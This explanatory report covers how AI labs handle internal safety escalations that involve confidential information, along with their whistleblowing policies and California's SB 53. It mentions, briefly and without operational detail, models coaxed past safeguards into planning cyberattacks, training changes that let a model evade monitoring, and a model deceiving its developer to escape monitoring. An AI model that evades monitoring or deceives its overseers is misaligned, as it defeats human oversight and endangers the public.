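# Internal escalation channels for AI lab safety concerns that depend on confidential information

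## What is an internal escalation channel, and why does confidential information complicate it?

An internal escalation channel is an organization's set procedure for passing a concern to someone with more authority than the people who normally handle it. Banks, hospitals and airlines have long had these channels. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), now have them too.

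A researcher who thinks her team skipped a safety test will usually tell her manager, and the concern can then go up the chain of command, from manager to manager, as far as the chief executive. An internal escalation channel gives her another way to report it if the chain of command fails because a manager disagrees, forgets, or ordered the shortcut himself. The channel may be a web form, a hotline or a named executive. In each case, the procedure specifies the recipient in advance, which is the person or body that receives the report and must act on it.

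An employee of an AI lab often cannot describe a danger without revealing something the company has good reason to keep secret, such as how an unreleased model works or where its security is weak. As a result, the concern may not reach the people best placed to judge it impartially.

### Who decides in an AI lab

Roughly speaking, research teams design and train the models, safety teams test them for dangerous abilities and build safeguards, executives decide what to release, and the board of directors oversees the executives. These responsibilities can move between teams. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents.

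The decisions are supposed to follow a safety framework, a lab's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimize the risks of a model with "High" dangerous capability before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards in place during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to require. Senior leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

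OpenAI has since added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules. Severe harms under the framework include a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The framework also lists "employee escalation" as one way the company may learn of a safety incident, along with automated monitoring and user complaints.

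Anthropic's counterpart is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework under which the company publishes reports on the risks of its models, redacting details such as its training methods. Some decisions go higher than the executives. For example, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body with a say in choosing directors) must approve if Anthropic goes ahead partly because its model adds little to existing risk.

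A framework gives an employee a standard to measure the company against. Reporting that "we released this model before finishing the test our own rules require" is much easier than reporting that "I think this model is dangerous and our rules don't cover the reason."

### Four routes for a concern

That employee has four routes. She can discuss the problem in the ordinary way, with colleagues and managers. She can use the internal channel. She can go to a government authority, such as a regulator or a state attorney general. Or she can tell the public, usually through a journalist or in a post announcing her resignation.

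Most people seem to raise a concern inside their organization before taking it outside. *Call on AI Companies*, from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which pays rewards for tips about misconduct. Three-quarters of the people who received these rewards had first tried to fix the problem internally. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist who worked on the Edward Snowden documents writes that nearly all the sources he has dealt with raised the matter informally, often more than once, then tried an official channel and failed, and only then called a reporter.

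Neither sample comes from AI labs, and both include only people who took their complaints outside the company. Selecting only those people probably understates the share who reported internally, because anyone whose complaint the company settled never went to the SEC or a newspaper.

The order also makes sense given the consequences of each step. Research consists largely of arguing about results, so a safety worry often starts as a technical disagreement, and a colleague can often say within minutes whether it holds up. A formal report creates a record that names the person who filed it, or at least lets others suspect who did. Going to a regulator brings in lawyers. Publication is irreversible and can end a career.

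People do skip steps and return to earlier ones, though. When the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly quit Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, one former colleague wrote that he had taken "the group chat public," according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Staff had been discussing the worry for some time. His public resignation then prompted some workers at the leading labs to return to internal channels and urge their top executives to pause development.

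### What a recipient needs

A report of a safety concern does little good unless its recipient is allowed to see the confidential material, can understand it, has the authority to act on it, and is not implicated in the problem.

The obvious obstacle to raising a concern outside the lab is that employees may not be allowed to share the evidence. Labs restrict sensitive material to people whose work requires it, a rule called need-to-know, and bind employees by contract not to pass it on. In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of recklessness. The New York Times article about them included only one specific complaint from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organizers, which was that some staff believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* offered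 one possible explanation for so few specifics, which was that the employees had signed agreements forbidding them to say more. Readers could not tell whether the case was weak or whether strong evidence had been left out. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee chose not to quote private conversations without permission, and conceded that this removed material that would have supported his argument.

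A recipient may be allowed to read a report but unable to assess it. AIWI gives the example of reports that reach a human resources department that does not know how to handle them. An employee might report, for instance, that a test for dangerous biology skills understates a model's ability because the testers gave the model too few attempts. An HR officer trained on harassment cases could not tell whether the problem is serious or minor, and would probably ask the testers' manager.

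The people who receive a concern may also lack the power to act on it. Suppose OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sees an employee's evidence that a safeguard is too weak, understands it and agrees. The group recommends a stronger safeguard, but leadership rejects the recommendation, as the framework allows. The model then ships without the stronger safeguard unless the board's committee steps in.

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, former OpenAI employee William Saunders describes an imaginary company's hotline as an example of how not to set one up. Calls go to a single board member, who can tell who is calling and can suppress anything embarrassing. AIWI says it is not uncommon for a report to go straight to the managers it accuses, who then intimidate the person who wrote it.

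These tests conflict because the people inside a lab with permission to see the confidential information, and the expertise and power to act on it, are mostly the people who made the disputed decision. Independent people are easy to find outside the lab, but they don't have permission. Saunders proposes sending the report to several recipients at once: every member of the board, a regulator if the matter falls within its remit, and a technically expert government body with no regulatory power. None of them passes every test alone, but together they might. However, this means more people hold the secret, and each may assume that another will act.

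### Why the evidence is so often secret

AI concerns run into the permission problem constantly, because what worries the employee is usually still internal to the company. In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources worried that AI's power was growing faster than human control over it. The public had never used the models they feared, so outsiders could not check the claim by trying them.

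Test results are also sensitive, because a detailed account of how a model can help an attacker could partly serve as instructions. Model designs and training methods are sensitive because they are what competitors would most like to copy. So are security gaps, such as a weakness that would let a thief take a model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and they are enough to run a copy of it.

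Some of the information a company marks confidential deserves less protection than the rest. Saunders separates trade secrets, which would help another organization replicate a system, from other private information, such as internal discussions and safety measures that confer no competitive advantage. If managers say openly in meetings that they don't care whether their system treats people fairly, an employee could repeat that without revealing how the system works. This distinction lets employees disclose many concerns, but it works less well for security gaps. Publishing a description of a security gap helps attackers even if it gives competitors nothing to copy. Secrecy then protects the public as well as the company, so the report has to go to someone who already has access to the information or to an authority that can keep it confidential.

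The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold (2025), who support such laws, accept in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that too broad a law might let a disgruntled employee give technical secrets to a competitor with impunity.

Employees complain that they cannot tell what conduct is allowed. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reported both accounts of OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the fall of 2026. The researchers said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken, and the company said they had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in a letter to the company's oversight bodies (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) that remaining staff had to guess what conduct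 was now grounds for dismissal.

Many concerns about AI also involve no allegation that anyone broke the law. Bullock and Arnold give the example of a company that trains a record-breaking model. A routine internal test reveals that, with some coaxing past its safeguards, the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to keep up with its rivals, the company adds protections that its own employees think anyone could get around, and it misrepresents the test results in public. A creative prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but when Bullock and Arnold wrote in mid-2025, it was at best uncertain whether this conduct was illegal. California's general whistleblower statute, then the most important protection for staff at these companies, covered only reports of lawbreaking, so an employee who took the test results to a government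 agency might have had no legal recourse if the company fired her.

California and the European Union have since adopted AI rules that include whistleblower protections. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarizes them for lab staff. Some gaps will be hard for any statute to close. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that even a law framed around public health might not clearly cover something as unusual as the risk from AI persuasion. When there is no rule to check the facts against, the person receiving a concern has to assess a technical forecast of harm that has not happened yet, which takes much more expertise than recognizing a forged invoice.

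### How the present debate began

The current argument over channels started with OpenAI's exit agreement for departing employees, which Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, described in May 2024. In a passage reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison, she wrote that the agreement forbade them ever to criticize the company or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars. According to VentureBeat, Kokotajlo chose to give up his equity so that he could speak.

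Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his apology. Saunders wrote that Altman had tried to minimize the problem and claim ignorance.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on May 23 the company told former employees it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism, except where the ban was mutual. The memo, which CNBC saw, came with a promise to drop the clause from standard departure paperwork. The release still left some people unsure what they could say. In an online forum discussion, *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI*, one former employee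 said he was free to criticize OpenAI but apparently still barred from mentioning that the agreement had existed, until he asked HR for permission and received it.

So former staff could now voice opinions. They still could not share confidential evidence, and this became the subject of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 4, 2024. Thirteen people signed it, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees and two with ties to Google DeepMind. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. They argued that confidentiality agreements left them free to raise their concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them, and they asked AI companies to accept four principles:

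1. No agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and no retaliation against critics through their vested economic benefits.
2. A verifiably anonymous process for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise.
3. A culture in which current and former employees may raise such concerns openly, including in public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
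4. No retaliation against those who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The letter shifted the argument from the right to criticize toward the need for a working channel. In its fourth principle, the signatories accept that staff should first use an adequate process, once one exists, in return for being able to go public if it fails. Saunders gives a clear case of failure, in which the company promises a response within 30 days and none arrives. But a company could respond on day 29 with a reasoned refusal that the employee thinks is wrong, and the principles do not settle who then decides whether the process has failed.

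Whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally restricted staff from speaking out about risks, ABC News reported in July 2024 (*OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). On August 1, US Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling legally protected reports to regulators. In October, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its internal policy for raising concerns.

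On July 30, 2025, AIWI launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies, backed by more than 30 organizations and experts. OpenAI was still the only leading developer with a public whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025). The campaign asked companies, at a minimum, to publish their policies, including who may report, to whom, on what timeline and with what protection. A more ambitious request, set out in AIWI's *AI Companies*, was for evidence that the system works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, and how many of the people who made them later left. One company, which AIWI has not named, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

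In December 2025 Anthropic released a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not its rules for other kinds of misconduct, as AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains. The next month OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a thirteen-page one. It is hard to say how much the campaign contributed to these changes. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun its revision before the group sent its criticisms, and the new text refers to the California law passed in the meantime. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies by the end of January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

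## What happens to a safety report inside OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs?

By mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still the only leading labs to have published rules for their escalation channels. OpenAI accepts almost any concern about AI safety but promises little about what it will do next. Anthropic promises to investigate, but its published policy covers only breaches of its own safety framework.

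The researcher who thinks her team skipped a safety test is raising a question of fact (did the team run the test?) and a question of judgment (did this model need it?). The labs treat these questions differently.

### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated January 12, 2026, covers two kinds of reports: misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, with examples ranging from embezzlement to bullying. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm its customers, third parties or society. Gaps in testing, weak safeguards and new risks from a model's growing abilities all count.

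The skipped test could count as either misconduct or an AI safety concern. OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its AI policies as misconduct, but it lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an AI safety concern. So the classification depends on whether the team meant to break the rule, which the researcher probably doesn't know. "We ran out of time" could describe a mistake or a choice. OpenAI doesn't explain who decides, but it invites people to report behavior even if they are unsure that it amounts to misconduct. If she suspects intent, she has good reason to write that down, because OpenAI makes much firmer promises about misconduct.

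A researcher at OpenAI could report misconduct to her manager, HR, Legal, the security investigators or Compliance, the department that checks whether the company follows the law and its own rules. She could also report it anonymously, in writing or by voice, through the Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigation team, which gathers documents, interviews the people involved and decides whether anyone broke a law or policy. Depending on how serious the allegation is, OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee. Unless there are extenuating circumstances, the researcher gets an update within 30 days of her report. If the case involved retaliation, discrimination or harassment, OpenAI may also check on her 30 to 45 days after closing it.

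Management becomes involved again near the end of this process, when the investigator takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on an outcome and any discipline. Presumably that excludes a manager who is under investigation, but the only conflict check OpenAI describes comes earlier, when it assigns the case.

If OpenAI classifies the skipped test as an AI safety concern, most of this no longer applies. OpenAI would prefer that she raise it in ordinary research, product development and launch discussions. She may escalate it to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time, and the ban on retaliation still applies. Compliance then reviews the concern with people who know the subject, to establish whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information.

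After that review, Compliance and the experts may either conclude that she has raised a business or policy decision that the appropriate people are already handling, or pass her concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says that none of this is a formal investigation. It promises to tell her when the review has ended but sets no deadline, and it warns that the result may not satisfy her.

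Compliance checks how the company made the decision and leaves others to judge whether it was right. If the Safety Advisory Group approved the model without knowing about the skipped test, Compliance should catch the problem. If the group knew and approved the model anyway, Compliance can close the matter even if no one has reconsidered whether the model is safe.

### Is OpenAI's reason good enough?

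OpenAI says that evaluating and resolving safety concerns can be a "high context endeavor" and that people can disagree about them in good faith.

This reasoning has some merit. Competent researchers disagree about how much testing is enough, and a compliance officer who overruled them would often make things worse. A process designed to establish whether somebody broke a rule is also a poor way to judge a forecast. But a non-expert can find out who made a decision and what they knew at the time. If Compliance keeps to those questions, it can catch a common failure, where bad news never reaches the people in charge, without reopening every technical dispute already decided.

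But that reason doesn't justify everything OpenAI uses it for. OpenAI doesn't need technical context to acknowledge a report, or to say after 30 days that the review is still under way. It could promise both without promising to resolve a hard question by a fixed date.

Good-faith disagreement also doesn't explain why the safety track has no stated conflict check. If anything, a check matters more here, because the people who know most about a disputed test are often those who ran it or chose to skip it. AIWI noted that OpenAI does not specify whether its subject matter experts come from inside or outside the company. In its survey answers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular comparison of labs by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, OpenAI reported that it could consult internal experts while withholding case details where necessary, and could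 engage outside experts without management's approval. These powers are useful, but the policy does not tell employees that they exist or when Compliance will use them.

Some safety concerns center on a simple factual question, such as whether a team ran a particular test. OpenAI could investigate that question and still leave it to experts to judge whether the test mattered.

A bad decision is harder to address when the right people made it with all the information. If OpenAI's leadership hears the Safety Advisory Group's case for a stronger safeguard and rejects it, Compliance could apply its own test faithfully and find nothing wrong. Compliance could also send the concern to the Safety and Security Committee, but it doesn't have to. AIWI found no appeal process in the policy, and no way for a dissatisfied employee to take the concern to the committee herself. The Future of Life Institute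 recommends removing leadership's power to overrule the advisory group.

OpenAI could reasonably object that a guaranteed hearing before the committee would overload its members with technical disputes. It could limit that right to certain concerns, such as alleged breaches of the Preparedness Framework or risks of severe harm. The present policy doesn't distinguish between concerns in this way, so one about a biased chatbot goes through the same discretionary process as one about a dangerous biology capability.

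### What changed at OpenAI, and what didn't

Even so, the 2026 safety track is an improvement on the 2024 policy. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), an employee could report a breach of an AI safety law or policy as misconduct, but the company sent complaints about launches, research plans and strategy to "the appropriate teams" in charge of the subject. The complaint from the researcher with the skipped test might have gone to the team she was complaining about. The older policy set no deadlines, and reporters who gave their names might receive feedback "on a case-by-case basis."

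OpenAI has also put Compliance at the center of the process, reducing Legal's role. Transformer had pointed out that the legal team handling reports would also have to respond on the company's behalf in any resulting dispute. A company lawyer's duty is to the company, and may require advice that hurts the employee. The benefit of the change depends on how independent Compliance is, which AIWI found still unclear because OpenAI has not published the governance details that would settle it.

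Some changes are less helpful to the reporter. In 2024 OpenAI prohibited its staff from trying to find out who had sent an anonymous report, but the new policy doesn't repeat that ban. Instead, OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify an Integrity Line user, and can exchange messages with the user through the line without learning who they are. Where it works, a technical barrier protects the reporter better than a rule does, but it won't stop what the old ban also prohibited, a colleague trying to guess who wrote the report from its contents.

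OpenAI's definition of retaliation now explicitly includes subtle treatment, such as isolating someone because she raised a concern. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management," which is sensible in principle, since reporting a concern shouldn't protect anyone from an ordinary poor review. But a hostile manager would probably describe retaliation in those terms, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it would tell the two apart.

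Staff may still go to a government authority without telling OpenAI first. In the announcement that accompanies the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets and forbids the latter except in protected disclosures. The policy lists leaking to the media, removing internal information and using unauthorized communication channels as misconduct. It counts taking documents outside OpenAI's IT system as theft, unless the law protects the act. Compliance and Security may therefore handle a safety report and later investigate its author for mishandling the evidence.

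The January text was still the current version on OpenAI's site in July 2026.

### Anthropic's narrower channel

In February 2026 Anthropic internally revised its December 2025 policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to match a rewritten RSP. Anthropic (2026) posted the revision on March 24. By July it had updated the RSP three more times, and its notes on those updates mention no further change to the reporting rules.

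The February revision added a way to ask informally whether something might breach the RSP. This helps the researcher, who may not know whether the RSP required the skipped test and can find out without accusing anyone. But Anthropic's promises to investigate, document its findings and tell the board apply to reports. If an employee asks informally and accepts a reassuring answer, there may be no record for the board to see.

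To make a formal report, she can send an email or use an anonymous hotline. According to AIWI, Anthropic runs the hotline on NAVEX, an outside company's reporting system. By default the report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, but she can choose another senior leader instead.

Anthropic says that under version 3.0 of the RSP, the officer who receives these reports by default also approves decisions to develop or deploy models and makes judgment calls on what the RSP means. He and the chief executive make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. So if the researcher reports that a risk assessment left out a required test, the report goes by default to someone who signed off on that assessment and can decide whether the RSP required the test.

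He is still a sensible default for many reports. He can see the confidential material, is likely to understand it, and has the authority to fix the problem. When a team has broken the rules without his knowledge, few people in the company could act faster. Reporting to him becomes a problem when the report is about his own judgment.

Anthropic offers some protection against this. In the RSP, it commits to giving staff at least one alternative recipient who is an executive and does not report to the officer. It also promises that when a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient will be a board member. The December reporting policy had sent such reports to Anthropic's president. The revised reporting policy does not include the promise of a board member, so an employee who reads only that policy could miss it. Anthropic also does not require this board member to be independent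 of management, so an executive with a board seat would satisfy the commitment.

Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, correct any problem it confirms, and keep a record of the report and its findings. It sets no deadline more specific than "promptly." Every quarter it updates the board on reports of possible noncompliance, substantiated or not. If it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

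The quarterly update is probably the best feature of the design, because an executive who wrongly dismisses a complaint still has to account for it to the board. The update's value depends on how much detail the board receives, since "two reports, neither substantiated" would give directors little to ask about. Three months is also long enough for the company to release a new model. A wrongly dismissed report does not trigger the faster notice, which applies only after Anthropic has decided that a report was right.

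Under OpenAI's published policy, by contrast, a safety concern need not reach the board if Compliance considers it adequately handled. The researcher's report of the skipped test would be more likely to reach directors at Anthropic, but only if the RSP required the test.

That proviso has become more important. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and declined to commit to the latter on its own. It also describes the goals in its new safety roadmap as public targets and "not hard commitments." An employee may correctly conclude that a model falls well short of the industry-wide recommendations without having found any noncompliance. A channel limited to breaches of a lab's safety framework covers less when the lab loosens that framework.

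Anthropic has a broader internal whistleblowing policy that covers violations of the law and of the company's own policies and standards. In a late 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, it said its rules also cover credible safety concerns when no specific policy has been broken. An employee with such a concern may well have somewhere to take it, but Anthropic hasn't published the broader policy, so outsiders can't tell who would receive the concern or whether the board would hear about it.

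### Reporting without the technical details

Anthropic also tells staff to leave sensitive code and protected technical details out of their reports. When a concern depends on confidential information, those details may be the evidence.

The precaution protects confidential material, since reports may pass through an outside company's system and reach people who would not normally see it. A collection of reports describing the weakest points in a lab's security would be valuable to steal. The rule also protects reporters, who might otherwise break need-to-know rules while reporting someone else's violation.

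The instruction is a small obstacle to reporting the skipped test. The researcher can name the model and the test and explain why she thinks nobody ran it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer can have someone check. The instruction is a bigger obstacle when the concern is about a technical detail, such as a change to the training code that lets a model learn to evade monitoring. Without the code, the recipient must either trust an assertion from someone who may be anonymous or look for evidence.

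Asking the team that wrote the code could warn the people under suspicion and might reveal who complained. It is safer for the recipient to go back to the reporter, which should be possible at Anthropic because the Future of Life Institute gives it full marks for letting investigators and anonymous reporters exchange messages. But a board member or an executive from another department may have no access to the systems that hold the evidence. The rule therefore works best when the recipient already knows the technical details, as the Responsible Scaling Officer usually does. An employee who avoids him for the sake of independence may end up with someone who can't check her claim.

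OpenAI gives no equivalent instruction in its policy. It promises to share what a reporter provides only with a limited number of people on a strict need-to-know basis, but doesn't specify how much technical detail she may include. Because OpenAI lists many security offenses, a cautious employee might leave out the same material anyway.

Anthropic eases the access problem in another way, by sharing unredacted risk reports with its regular-clearance staff. The RSP describes these employees as people who could object if the public version left out too much. Many more people can therefore compare what the company tells the public with what it knows. They can also raise concerns about a document their colleagues have already read, so they have less need to copy secrets into a complaint.

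### The labs that keep their policies private

The Future of Life Institute found in late 2025 that Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's code of conduct lists ways for employees and its extended workforce to raise concerns, and forbids retaliation against them. In the institute's survey, Google reported that its rules cover breaches of its safety framework, pressure to suppress safety concerns, and credible safety concerns that break no rule. Google appears to promise to acknowledge a report within 7 days, give an update within 30 and deliver an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the person who reported the concern appears to have a right to escalate to leadership or outside authorities.

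On paper, those would be stronger commitments than either OpenAI or Anthropic has published for AI safety concerns, but they are answers on a questionnaire. In the 2026 survey, Google reported no changes and skipped the rest of the section, so the public still can't read the rules behind the answers. Employees can presumably read the rules, which matters most to someone with a concern today, but nobody outside can check whether Google follows them.

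Meta is building a channel specifically for AI risk. It told the institute in 2026 that employees would be able to report confidentially or anonymously. They could report breaches of Meta's safety framework, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, as well as specific and substantial dangers to public health or safety from catastrophic risk. All reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

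These recipients should understand the reports and have the power to act on them. But sending every report to the Chief AI Officer works poorly when the complaint is that Meta's AI leadership is moving too fast. Meta has not described an exception for that case or any role for the board. Its existing Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, which is available only to personnel, might provide for these.

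xAI disclosed much less. Its answers in late 2025 covered only violations of laws and regulations, which would exclude many of the concerns that AI researchers have. Employees could report to a manager, HR or Legal, or directly to a government authority. xAI allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the sender, and it set no deadlines. The skipped test would fall outside this scope unless skipping it was illegal.

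The institute found only partial information about other labs. Alibaba directs employees to a compliance officer, and Mistral refers to a formal policy and an anonymous channel but hasn't published the policy. The institute found no public policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai. Either company may still have a channel, but outsiders have no policy to assess.

### How outsiders rate the policies

AIWI first looks at whether a company's policy is public. A company that discloses little more than the existence of a policy is at Level 0. Publishing the policy brings it to Level 1, and publishing evidence of how the system performs brings it to Level 2. AIWI doesn't treat a small number of reports as a good sign, since it may mean that people don't trust the channel.

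AIWI welcomed Anthropic's commitment to monitor compliance with its reporting policy and subject it to internal and external reviews, the first such public commitment from a leading AI company. Anthropic had not explained what it would measure. It had previously shared some informal information about use of the channel in a review of the RSP with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Publishing such information regularly would go further, but it would not be unusual. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics about whistleblowing cases.

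AIWI and outside specialists also assessed OpenAI's 2024 policy using Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems and the EU's whistleblowing directive. In a preliminary reading of the 2026 version, AIWI judged that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. It gave OpenAI credit for Compliance's central role, the separate safety category and the new deadlines.

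OpenAI deserves only qualified credit for its deadlines, because they apply to reports of misconduct and not to the new category for safety concerns. AIWI's list of remaining gaps is otherwise persuasive. It includes the lack of any appeal, uncertainty over whether employees could enforce OpenAI's promises in court, and the lack of reporting on how well the system works. OpenAI also promises only its EU staff that it will seek their consent before passing on their identity. Some of AIWI's complaints concern duties under California's SB 53, such as monthly updates to the reporter, which OpenAI may fulfill in practice without mentioning them in the policy.

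The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index scored the whistleblowing policies of nine companies from 0 to 10 on 29 items. Most of the items came from the EU directive, International Chamber of Commerce guidelines and ISO 37002, the international standard for whistleblowing systems. The index also included items specific to AI, such as protection for people who report breaches of a safety framework. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Alibaba and Mistral each averaged 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0.

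The gap between Meta and xAI is informative, but the order of the top three isn't, because OpenAI's average depends heavily on how a few items are scored. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, which OpenAI's policy plainly offers. Correcting that item raises OpenAI's average to about 5.6. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for acknowledging reports within a week and giving feedback within three months. If those two items count for nothing, because neither deadline applies to AI safety concerns, the corrected average drops to about 4.8.

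Rules for complaints about executives are just as hard to score. Anthropic received a zero for lacking a separate channel, despite its commitment to send reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member. OpenAI received full marks after telling the institute that employees could report to a board member or committee, but its published policy names no such recipient, and AIWI found no separate process for misconduct by senior leaders. The scores differ partly because the institute accepts survey answers as well as published documents and gives a zero where it has no information, so a low score can reflect either a bad rule or an undisclosed one.

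This may also make the trend look better than it is. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave OpenAI 3.56, Anthropic 2.44 and Google DeepMind 1.54. By the institute's November edition, all three scored between 4.7 and 4.9. Google more than tripled its score without publishing a policy, so better disclosure to the institute probably explains much of the rise. The July edition also gave the ISO 37002 standard 8.35, which suggests the labs still had much room to improve.

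In the 2026 index, no company scored any points for tracking whether its channel works, having an outsider certify it, or monitoring for retaliation for at least a year after a case closes. Only Google scored for letting people who file reports appeal, with 5 out of 10, and only Meta received credit for training staff to use its system.

The institute also assesses companies' conduct alongside their written rules. It considered Meta's policy reasonable but thought the company had undermined it, particularly by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling exposed her to a $50,000 fine for each breach. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so its scores don't reflect later events.

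The table compares the reporting routes that the five largest US developers have described. The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI are based on their survey answers, and Meta's entries describe a protocol still in development.

| Lab and type of report | Recipient | Deadlines | Anonymity | Board access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misconduct | Manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or Integrity Line | Aims to acknowledge in 2 business days; update within 30 days, absent extenuating circumstances | Yes, with two-way messages | Possible notice to the Audit Committee, depending on seriousness |
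| OpenAI, AI safety concern | Ordinary discussion, Compliance or Integrity Line | None; notice when the review ends | Yes, with two-way messages | Safety and Security Committee, if Compliance escalates |
| Anthropic, RSP noncompliance | Responsible Scaling Officer by default, or another senior leader | "Promptly," with no number of days | Yes, with two-way messages | Quarterly updates on all reports; prompt notice of substantiated material risks; a board member receives reports about the officer |
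| Google DeepMind, unpublished policy | Apparently Compliance, Legal, HR, an ethics officer, the board or an outside party | Apparently 7 days to acknowledge, 30 to update and 90 to decide | Yes, with technical protection | Apparently direct |
| Meta, planned AI risk protocol | Internal governance function, Chief AI Officer, and Director of Alignment and Risk | None disclosed | Yes | None disclosed |
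| xAI, unpublished policy | Manager, HR or Legal | None | Yes, with no technical protection specified | None disclosed |

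## What does the law require of the channel, and where may confidential material lawfully go?

California requires the largest AI developers to give some of their staff an anonymous escalation channel, and European Union law requires a channel at most employers with 50 or more workers. US federal law doesn't require one for AI safety concerns. An employee can usually give trade secrets in confidence to a US government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. Her legal position is much weaker if the danger she wants to report doesn't break any law.

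### The channel that California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers," companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They may not use a rule or contract to stop certain employees from reporting certain dangers, or retaliate against those who do. Only a "large" frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also provide the anonymous channel.

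Outsiders can't always tell which companies these are, because labs often keep their computing figures private. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, could publicly identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer, according to its *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The number has presumably grown since then as models have grown.

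Covered employees have the right to use the channel. These are the staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, the theft of model weights if it leads to injury or property loss, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. LawAI points out that a broad reading would therefore cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow reading would cover only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide which reading applies.

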